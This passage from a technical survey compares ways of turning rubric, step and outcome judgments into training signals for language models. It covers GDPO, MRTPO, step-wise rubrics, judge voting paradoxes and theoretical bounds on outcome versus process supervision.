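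A judge can also read the whole checklist and choose one score. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses Gemini-2.5-Pro to write a rubric for each mathematics problem. The rubric targets known ways of reaching a right answer by bad reasoning, such as numerical coincidence. The result is a score from 0 to 10. A good judge could give B a low score without anyone setting a weight for the division. However, the number alone gives the training algorithm no information about which criterion B failed, and the judge's trade-offs are hard to inspect.

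The choice of criteria can hide errors before any judgments are combined. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) keeps a criterion only if meeting it correlates with right answers among the sampled responses. In the group of four, A and C divide correctly while A and B get the right answer. Correct division therefore has zero correlation with a right answer, and the method would drop that criterion even though B fails it. The final subtraction has a correlation of 0.58, so its criterion could stay. With more sampled responses, correct division would probably correlate with right answers too, but a mistake that never changes the answer would still have no correlation with it.

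### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO can erase differences even when the total reward preserves them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two responses and two pass/fail rewards. If one response fails both, the other might pass one or both. Its advantage is +0.71 in either case, because GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in size. (They use the sample standard deviation. With the population version used for the pens, it would be +1 in both cases.)

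Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)},$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for response $i$. A further normalisation over the batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Passing both tests now earns +1.41 before that last stage, and passing one earns +0.71.

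In the pens example, GDPO makes B's total negative. It normalises the answer scores to +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the mean step scores to +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so B's total is −0.41. Adding the scores first and normalising afterwards gave B +0.30. The answer scores in this group vary about twice as much as the mean step scores, so they have about twice the influence on a plain sum. But GDPO doesn't always protect against flawed positives. If the second reward is the minimum step score instead of the mean, B's total is +0.42.

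Normalising each reward separately doesn't always distinguish responses either. *GDPO* gives the example of three responses with equal totals, where the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. It claims non-zero advantages, but the second reward is one minus the first, so the normalised values cancel and all three advantages are zero.

GDPO has had mixed results in practice. Over five runs of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, GDPO produced higher average accuracy than GRPO (32.8% against 30.2%) and more correct formatting (80.7% against 76.3%). But *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found GDPO worse than GRPO at estimating the fat, carbohydrate and protein in photographed meals, with an average error of 38.7% against 35.0%.

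Liu and colleagues also show that changing a reward's weight can have little effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with one reward for right answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was right worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer who cares mostly about accuracy would accept that tradeoff.

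### Sending each judgment to the text it concerns

GDPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Separate checks cover the response's format, whether the query runs, and whether it returns the right result. The credit for passing some checks outweighs the penalty for the wrong result, so GDPO reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column.

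For example, suppose that in a group of eight responses, six have the right format, five contain queries that run, and two return the right result. A response that fails only the last check gets +0.58 for format, +0.77 for running and −0.58 for its result, so every token receives the total, +0.77.

Zhai and colleagues' method, Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO), estimates which tokens each reward depends on. Each check relies on some information, such as the required format, the database's error message or a reference query. The policy re-reads its own response with all this information in the prompt, then again with one check's information removed. Let $q_{k,t}$ measure how much removing the information for reward $k$ changes the policy's predictions at token $t$, and let $\bar q_k$ be the average over the response. The token's share of that reward's advantage is

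$$w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},$$

with $\beta=0.5$ in the main experiments. The weights average 1, so the method moves credit around within a response without changing the total.

In the invented example, if the wrong column has no relevance to the format, average relevance to whether the query runs, and twice the average relevance to the result, its advantage falls from +0.77 to +0.20. If the other two stay the same, the advantage becomes negative only when the column's relevance to the result is more than about 2.7 times the average. Zhai and colleagues found that selected columns held 10% of the result reward's relevance, twice their share of the tokens. MRTPO may therefore weaken the reinforcement of a wrong column in many queries without reversing it.

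AnchorCredit is for tasks where the model reasons and then fills in several fields, such as a product's weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. If the whole response shares a single advantage, errors in the weight and dimensions can penalise correct reasoning about folding. Li and colleagues measure the model's attention to each reasoning sentence while it writes each field. A sentence gets the advantage of the field it is most clearly linked to, or the response-level advantage if the link is unclear.

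*Rubrics to Tokens* instead trains a separate model to predict which tokens are relevant to each criterion. If a response breaks a rule against using the word "ride", the penalty falls mainly on that word. Omissions are harder to locate. When a response should have begun with "My Answer:" but left out "My", the predicted relevance was low for every token. MRTPO handled some omissions better. When quotation marks were missing, it assigned the relevance to the opening token, where the marks should have been.

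In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a judge link each rubric item to a numbered step in a mathematics response. They first checked 1,000 responses from Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in responses with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in responses with wrong answers were correct. A single reward per response reinforces those wrong steps and penalises those correct ones.

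Their method compares step 1 with the other responses' step 1, step 2 with step 2, and so on, then adds the result to the outcome advantage. If the rubric simply marks each step of the pens solutions as valid or not, the advantages are:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome feedback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.00 | +1.58 | +1.58 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −0.73 | +1.58 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −0.42 | −2.73 | −1 |
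| D | −2.00 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −1 |

After "12 ÷ 3 =", the update now raises the 4, lowers the 3 and leaves the 6 unchanged, whereas outcome feedback raised only the 6. B's wrong division goes unpenalised because the right answer offsets the penalty, but its wrong multiplication is still penalised. The comparison assumes that steps in the same position do the same part of the calculation. If D began by restating the question, its division would be compared with the other solutions' multiplications.

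All four methods improved on a version that gave each response a single advantage:

| Method | How it links judgments to text | Result | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise rubrics | a judge names the step | average on six mathematics benchmarks from 69.0% to 72.5% | not stated |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | a trained relevance model | 2.5 points more prompts with every instruction followed | 8.5% more GPU time |
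| MRTPO | predictions with and without a check's information | database queries from 71.6% to 73.2% correct | 10–20% longer training steps |
| AnchorCredit | attention from each field to the reasoning | error in product weight from 30.9% to 25.1% | 13% of each training step |

Zhai and colleagues provide the best evidence that the location of credit matters, because they tested MRTPO with a control missing from most work on token weights. Shuffling the weights within each response lowered the score on database queries from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. Using one set of weights for all three rewards gave 72.6%. So most of the gain came from putting credit on the right tokens, and some came from treating each reward separately. In tool calling, which had only two rewards, MRTPO finished close to GDPO but learned the required format much faster.

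The AnchorCredit figures come from one trained model per method. Over three training runs, the error in weight fell only from 28.4% to 26.1%. Giving separate credit to the reasoning alone produced nearly the full improvement, and giving it to the fields alone barely helped. This suggests that the benefit comes from not penalising correct reasoning for errors elsewhere.

The evidence from step-wise rubrics is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues report that the share of AIME 2025 problems solved with entirely correct reasoning rose from 34.5% (10 of 29 responses) to 46.7% (14 of 30), but these are small samples. In another test, merging the rubric and outcome rewards into one number before normalising gave 72.1% on the six benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for the full method. It is unclear from the paper whether the merged version still gave each step its own credit. If it didn't, most of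 the gain came from something other than keeping the judgments separate.

None of these methods can supply a missing judgment. If the only judgment is a check of the answer, training would still reinforce B's wrong 6.

### When judges disagree about where the error is

Developers can use several judges to reduce the effect of any one judge's mistakes. Suppose three judges read a three-step solution, and each finds a different step wrong:

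| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | wrong | right | right | reject |
| Judge 2 | right | wrong | right | reject |
| Judge 3 | right | right | wrong | reject |
| Majority | right | right | right | reject |

When each judge finds an error in a different step of a three-step solution, all three steps pass when voted on separately, so the solution counts as valid even though every judge found something wrong. If the judges vote on the whole solution instead, they reject it unanimously, but the result doesn't show that they disagreed about which step was wrong.

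This is a version of the *discursive dilemma*, which comes from the study of courts. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes the usual example, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each claim therefore has majority support, but two of the three judges find the defendant not liable.

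Christian List and Philip Pettit were the first to treat the problem mathematically, in 2002. They proved that no procedure meeting a few natural conditions can always avoid this kind of inconsistency. Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent opinions from the judges, count all judges equally, and decide every claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) summarises the result.

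A developer has to accept some drawback when choosing how to combine judgments. *Premise-based* voting lets the majority decide each step and then infers the verdict on the whole, but according to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), it's possible that only a minority of the judges draw that final inference themselves. In the three-step example, none of them does. *Conclusion-based* voting counts only the verdicts on the whole, so it can't produce step labels.

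Whether voting on steps or on whole solutions works better depends on why the judges disagree. If their objections are random false alarms, voting on steps is much better. Suppose three independent judges, who each wrongly flag 2% of good steps, assess a correct 50-step solution. Each judge rejects the solution 64% of the time, and a majority rejects it 70% of the time. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) sets out the Condorcet jury theorem, under which majorities become more reliable as juries grow if each member is right more than half the time. Here each judge is right only 36% of the time, so the majority is less reliable than a single judge. If the judges vote on each step instead, they reject the solution only when at least two wrongly flag the same step, which happens about 6% of the time.

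Voting on steps discards a correct warning when the judges notice a real fault but assign it to different steps. This plausibly happens in hard mathematics, where the experts who labelled ProcessBench often disagreed about the first error. When an argument has a gap, one reader may mark the unjustified claim and another the wrong conclusion two lines later.

A developer can keep both pieces of information by taking both votes and sending the solution for another reading when the votes conflict. The judges could then see one another's objections before voting again. With the judges in the calculation, the votes would conflict on only 0.6% of correct three-step solutions, but on about 64% of correct 50-step solutions.

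Adding judges also helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three samples from one model all accept "12 ÷ 3 = 6", both kinds of vote accept it too.

### What a single number does well

Some combining is unavoidable because training can only make a token more or less likely in a given context. All the judgments that apply to the token must therefore end up as one coefficient. MRTPO sends each reward to different tokens, but it still adds the rewards together at every token.

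A weighted sum at least makes the trade-off explicit. In the pens rubric, the correct division is worth 3, as much as the three points for presentation together, and a developer who disagrees can change that weight. Normalising each reward separately makes the trade-off harder to see. Under GDPO, the difference between passing and failing a test is worth one divided by the standard deviation. That quotient is 2 if half the group passes and about 3 if one in eight does. Two rewards with equal weights can therefore have unequal influence, and the balance changes as the policy improves.

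Averaging judgments into one number also reduces noise. If ten equally weighted criteria have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The combined score can also retain useful detail from the individual judgments, as SDPO's averaged scores did.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the judgments share. If a judge model overrates confident writing, it may score a confident response too high on every criterion, and training will teach the policy to write confidently. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. It compares the two judges' total scores and counts the criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects. The count can reveal errors that the totals hide, because a judge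 that overrates a response on one criterion and underrates it on another can still give the right total.

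## Which methods need dense feedback, and when it is necessary

Many methods vary the update within a response, but few need anyone to judge the individual steps. The table lists what each method requires. KTO, the response-level method that Step-KTO extends, learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of responses.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Unit judged | Unit at which the update varies | Extra model or sampling |
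|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | preference pairs | response | response | reference model |
| KTO | a good or bad label per response | response | response | reference model |
| PPO | answer check or reward model | response | token | critic, rollouts |
| GRPO | answer check or reward model | response | response | a group of rollouts per prompt |
| Step-DPO | the first wrong step and a correct alternative | step | step | reference model, an error-finder, sampled corrections |
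| Step-KTO | step labels and an answer check | step and response | step | reference model, judge model |
| Process GRPO | step scores | step | step | PRM, a group of rollouts |
| PURE | step scores | step | step | PRM, a group of rollouts |
| PRIME | answer check | response | token or step | a second language model, a group of rollouts |
| TBPO | preference pairs | response | token | reference model |
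| On-policy distillation | a teacher | token | token | teacher model, student rollouts |
| SDPO | error messages or successful attempts | response | token | a slowly changing copy of the policy, rollouts |

Only Step-DPO, Step-KTO, process GRPO and PURE need step labels, and a developer can produce those labels by checking the final answers of further rollouts. PPO, PRIME, TBPO and SDPO start from feedback on the whole response but can still give different tokens different updates. On-policy distillation is the only method in the table that uses separate feedback for every token, which the teacher model generates automatically.

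In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues treat granularity as a property of the training data, alongside its quality and the type of feedback. But DPO and TBPO can update at different granularities using the same preference pairs. Whether finer labels are ever necessary depends on what a learner could work out from enough response-level labels alone.

### When a total is enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two versions of one dataset. Both contain $n$ responses of $H$ steps each, written by an earlier policy, and every step earns a reward. The learner must find a policy that maximises the expected total reward. It sees the reward for each step in the process version, but only the total for each response in the outcome version.

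Suppose each valid step in the pens problem is labelled 1 and each invalid step 0. Solution B then has process labels of 0, 0 and 1, and an outcome label of 1. Solutions C and D both have an outcome label of 2.

Jia and colleagues convert the outcome version into the process version. They use half of the data to fit a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to each step, choosing the one whose totals best match the labels. They then use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and run any algorithm designed for step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ differs from its true value by at most about

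$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $C(\pi)$ measures how well the old data covers the new policy:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{old}}_h(s,a)}.$$

Here $d_h(s,a)$ is how often a policy is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The bound is useful only if the old data contains every state-action pair that the new policy visits reasonably often.

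The old policy's data doesn't need to contain the new policy's complete responses. Suppose a response consists of 20 choices between two options, and the old policy chose at random. If the state records only which choice comes next, each of the new policy's choices appears in half of the old responses, so $C=2$. The new policy's full sequence appears in only about one in a million old responses. Jia and colleagues show that coverage of single steps is enough for outcome labels, as it is for process labels, and that using outcome labels multiplies the amount of data needed by at most a power of $H$. Researchers had often assumed that outcome labels require coverage of whole responses, which can make the amount of data grow exponentially with length.

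The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted function might overrate one step by 0.5, underrate another by 0.5 and still match the totals. It would then overrate a new policy that takes the first step without the second.

The proof limits this by using the assumption that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Among the old responses that pass through a state $s$, the steps before $s$ carry no further information about the steps after it. The errors before and after $s$ therefore vary independently, and their variances add:

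$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{total error}\mid s)=\operatorname{Var}(\text{error before }s\mid s)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error after }s\mid s).$$

If the totals almost always match, states where either variance on the right is large must be rare in the old data, and the new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often. In every other state, the errors before and after that state are each close to a constant. Jia and colleagues then work through the response one step at a time to show that the total error stays small.

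This gives accurate values for policies but doesn't recover the true reward for each step. As with DPO's token rewards, a penalty could still move from D's wrong division to one of its later steps without changing any total.

### Coverage in a language model

For a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far, so the state at the last step contains almost the entire response. Covering single steps therefore amounts to covering whole responses. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to DPO, and suggest that the improvement matters more in areas such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

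The coverage coefficient can become very large even if the policy changes only slightly. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. For 10,000 tokens, the factor is about $10^{43}$. The bound with process labels contains the same coefficient, so neither kind of label has an advantage, but both bounds are of little practical use when the coefficient is this large.

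The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO and PPO sample new responses throughout training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from total rewards while collecting its own data. It also identifies a fundamental gap between outcome and step feedback in this setting, so the equivalence does not fully hold.

### Which rollout scores can serve as step rewards

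Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards that come from rollouts. Let $\mu$ be the policy that completes the rollouts, and $A^\mu$ its advantage. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)=J(\mu)+\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

$J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy.

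Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate the chance of success after each step, and that quantity doesn't have this property. Suppose $\mu$ always takes route Y, which leads to the right answer 80% of the time whatever step follows. Route X always leads to the right answer if one particular step follows, but $\mu$ never takes that step.

| Route | Chance of success after step 1 | After the best step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of advantages |
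|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 + 1 = +0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Adding up the advantages favours X, which is correct, but adding up the chances of success favours Y. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which using the chance of success as the reward loses at least a third of the highest possible reward.

The guarantee for advantages holds only if the advantage estimates are accurate for every step a policy might take, and it weakens in proportion to $H$. The advantages are also computed by checking final answers, so they still measure progress towards a correct answer rather than whether each step is valid.

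### What polynomial factors can hide

A difference of "polynomial factors" can be large when a response has thousands of steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate its size for responses of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner sees one label per response, between 0 and $H$, which equals the true total reward on average. If the existing data covers the best policy well, getting within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's expected total takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding lower bound for step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so using a single label adds a factor of $H$ to the number of responses needed.

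If the developer accepts a shortfall of 10% of the maximum total, $\varepsilon=0.1H$ and the two formulas become $100H^2$ and $100H$. Ignoring constants, that means 40,000 responses instead of 2,000 for 20 steps, and 10 billion instead of one million for 10,000 steps. Outcome labels therefore appear to need far more responses when every token counts as a step than when every line of a calculation does.

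Ren and Xie's hard case is a fixed sequence of $H$ decisions with two options each, so the learner has nothing to discover about the environment. A rough calculation shows where $H^4$ comes from. The noise in a label can be as large as $H$, so detecting a difference of $\delta$ between the options at one decision takes about $H^2/\delta^2$ responses. If bad choices at all $H$ decisions add up to a loss of $\varepsilon$, each one contributes $\delta=\varepsilon/H$, so the learner needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ responses. It would need fewer if the labels were less noisy.

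Jia and colleagues' theorem and this result both assume that the label measures the goal. They cover a judge who reports that B has one valid step without saying which one, but if the developer's goal is valid reasoning, they don't cover a verifier that checks only whether the answer is right. That verifier gives identical labels to a policy that always writes A and one that always writes B, so no amount of data from it can show which policy reasons correctly.

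### When every step must succeed

Outcome labels can be exponentially worse if the goal is a product of step rewards instead of a sum. Ren and Xie consider an *all-success* goal, in which each step earns 0 or 1 and a response counts as a success only if every step earns 1. They prove that for any learner working from a fixed set of $n$ labelled responses, there is a problem on which its expected shortfall is at least

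$$\frac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

Getting below 1/8 therefore takes more than $2^{H-2}$ responses, or about 262,000 for 20 steps and $2.8\times10^{14}$ for 50. This holds even when every action has a certain outcome and the coverage coefficient is at most 2.

A combination lock with a code of $H$ binary digits illustrates the problem. The old data consists of random guesses, each correct with probability $2^{-H}$, so nearly all the labels are zeros that reveal almost nothing. With step feedback, the learner can work out the whole code from a single guess by flipping the wrong digits. If the label instead gives the *number* of correct digits, the learner can find the code gradually by comparing guesses, which is why the theorem about totals still holds.

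Ren and Xie measure this loss of information by comparing how much two reward functions differ in their step rewards with how much they differ in the outcomes they predict:

$$\kappa=\max_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb E\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(R-R')^2\big]}.$$

Here $R$ and $R'$ are the outcomes under the two reward functions, and the averages are over the old data. For two codes that differ in one digit, the numerator is 1. The outcomes differ only when the guess is one of the two codes, so the denominator is $2\times2^{-H}$. The ratio is $2^{H-1}$, or about 524,000 for 20 digits. Ren and Xie prove that learning from outcomes needs only a polynomial number of responses when $\kappa$ and a related coefficient are small and the rule for combining step rewards has a suitable structure.

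Checking the final answer to a long calculation is more like the lock than a total, because one uncorrected mistake usually makes the answer wrong. But a pre-trained model doesn't guess at random. If it gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, it succeeds in 67% of its attempts, which provides plenty of successes for training with outcome feedback. If it gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Sampling fresh responses wouldn't solve the lock either, because every wrong code gets the same label. Step feedback is therefore most valuable on problems that the policy almost never solves, where GRPO's groups contain only wrong answers. A teacher's written solutions could also provide the missing successes.

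In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a smaller separation between outcome and step labels for training a verifier. Guo considers models that reach right answers equally often but make their mistakes at different steps. One hidden step has twice the usual error rate, and slightly lower error rates elsewhere keep the overall success rate the same. Guo concludes that outcome labels require about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels, where $n$ is the number of steps, which would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps.

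However, the two bounds in the theorem don't support this ratio. The error with step labels is at most $d\,n\ln(T/n)/T$ and the error with outcome labels is at least $d\,n\ln T/T$, where $T$ is the number of examples and $d$ measures the complexity of the models. The bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor. Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where solutions average 14.3 steps, which may be useful but doesn't establish the general formula.

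### What rankings leave out

The results about totals extend to comparisons if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Ren and Xie find the same dependence on length, multiplied by constants that depend on the comparisons. Ignoring smaller factors, the error in Jia and colleagues' bound grows as $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible totals. If one response is far better than another, judges nearly always prefer it, so further comparisons reveal little about how much better it is.

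In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show that comparisons can fail even when they are unlimited and free of mistakes. They assume that pre-training gives a language model a set of strategies for answering questions, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which question. The model can't tell some questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy, or mixture of strategies, for all the questions in such a group.

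For example, suppose a model can answer directly or check its work carefully, and can't tell in advance which questions are hard. These invented numbers show how useful each answer is:

| | Easy questions (70%) | Hard questions (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, case 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Careful, case 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Direct, case 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Careful, case 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

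In both cases, a perfect judge prefers the direct answer on every easy question and the careful answer on every hard one. The rankings are identical, but the careful strategy is better in case 1 and the direct strategy is better in case 2. No algorithm that uses only the rankings can pick the better strategy in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which the questions are voters and the strategies are candidates. A candidate acceptable to everyone can lose to one whom a majority slightly prefers. Earlier research had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points based on their position in each voter's ranking. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pre-trained model with $m$ strategies and any algorithm that learns from rankings, there is some goal for which the best achievable policy is better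 than the one the algorithm learns by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. They report that the problem remains under a version of the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, so noise in the comparisons doesn't always reveal the missing information.

This is a worst case and doesn't show that preference training usually fails. Zhao and colleagues argue that this case matters particularly for reasoning, because checking and backtracking make many answers slightly worse and a few much better. A developer could tell judges not to penalise unnecessary backtracking, but would first have to know that backtracking is worth keeping.

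Finer comparisons don't fix the problem, because a ranking of two steps also omits how much better one is than the other. Numerical scores can fix it, even if they are noisy and cover only the whole response. Preference pairs built from an answer key should also avoid it if right answers are worth 1 and wrong answers 0. Every win is then by the same margin, so counting wins and losses gives the difference in average reward between two strategies.

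### Experiments that vary the granularity

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul compared process and outcome rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on grade-school problems from GSM8K, using groups of five responses and the same settings for each reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The process reward was the share of steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Three other rewards were weighted averages of these two.

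| Weight on the process reward | Right answers on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% |

The ten-point gap between process and outcome rewards is too large to come from the choice of test questions, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. But each score comes from a single training run. Training with a small weight on the process reward scored 4.5 points lower than training with the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflict, though variation between runs could also explain the drop.

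The untrained model answered without writing out its reasoning, so the first row doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improved its reasoning.

The paper's abstract also describes process-only training as producing more valid reasoning, but its results table shows the opposite. On 45 test questions, 22% of the process-only model's responses had valid reasoning, compared with 40% of the outcome-only model's. The version with 90% process reward did best, at 60%. The process-only model's responses were also further from the reference length, and a smaller share of its steps matched the reference calculations (64% against 77%), even though its training had rewarded those matches.

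In both versions, GRPO receives one number per response, so the experiment changes the information in the score, but every token in a response still gets the same advantage. For the pens problem, a judge who compares the result of each line with the reference gives A, B, C and D scores of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. B and C then each get an advantage of +0.23, even on the tokens of their wrong steps. If the ten-point gap holds up in repeated runs, it will be evidence that richer feedback helps, but not that finer credit assignment does. Hübotter and colleagues' ablation of SDPO separated those two changes on a larger model.

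*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the opposite comparison, keeping the feedback the same and changing the granularity of the update. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. One estimate of the advantage gives every step credit for the result of the whole attempt, with a small adjustment for invalid actions. The other compares steps that different attempts took from the same observation, according to the rewards that followed. Neither needs step labels for progress or correct reasoning. The update combines them:

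$$A_t=(1-\lambda)A_t^{\text{episode}}+\lambda A_t^{\text{step}}.$$

| Weight on step-level credit, $\lambda$ | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 0.75 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 84.6% |
| Higher for more surprising responses | 96.9% |
| The adaptive weights, shuffled between steps | 88.5% |

Step-level credit alone did no better than episode-level credit, but combining them helped considerably. One likely reason is that step-level comparisons often rest on only a few attempts and can group situations that look the same but have different histories. The episode-level signal avoids those errors, though it is less precise about which steps deserve credit. Shuffling the weights within each attempt lowered the score, which suggests that it matters which steps receive the finer credit.

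The evaluation used 128 tasks with three random seeds, but the main result comes from one training run. The researchers also chose the checkpoint that scored highest on those tasks across about 60 evaluations, which probably inflates the scores. The table is therefore better evidence that mixing the two kinds of credit helps than that the adaptive rule beats the best fixed mixture. The step-level comparison may be harder to use for mathematical reasoning, because long written solutions rarely share much text, whereas agents can return to the same observation in different attempts.
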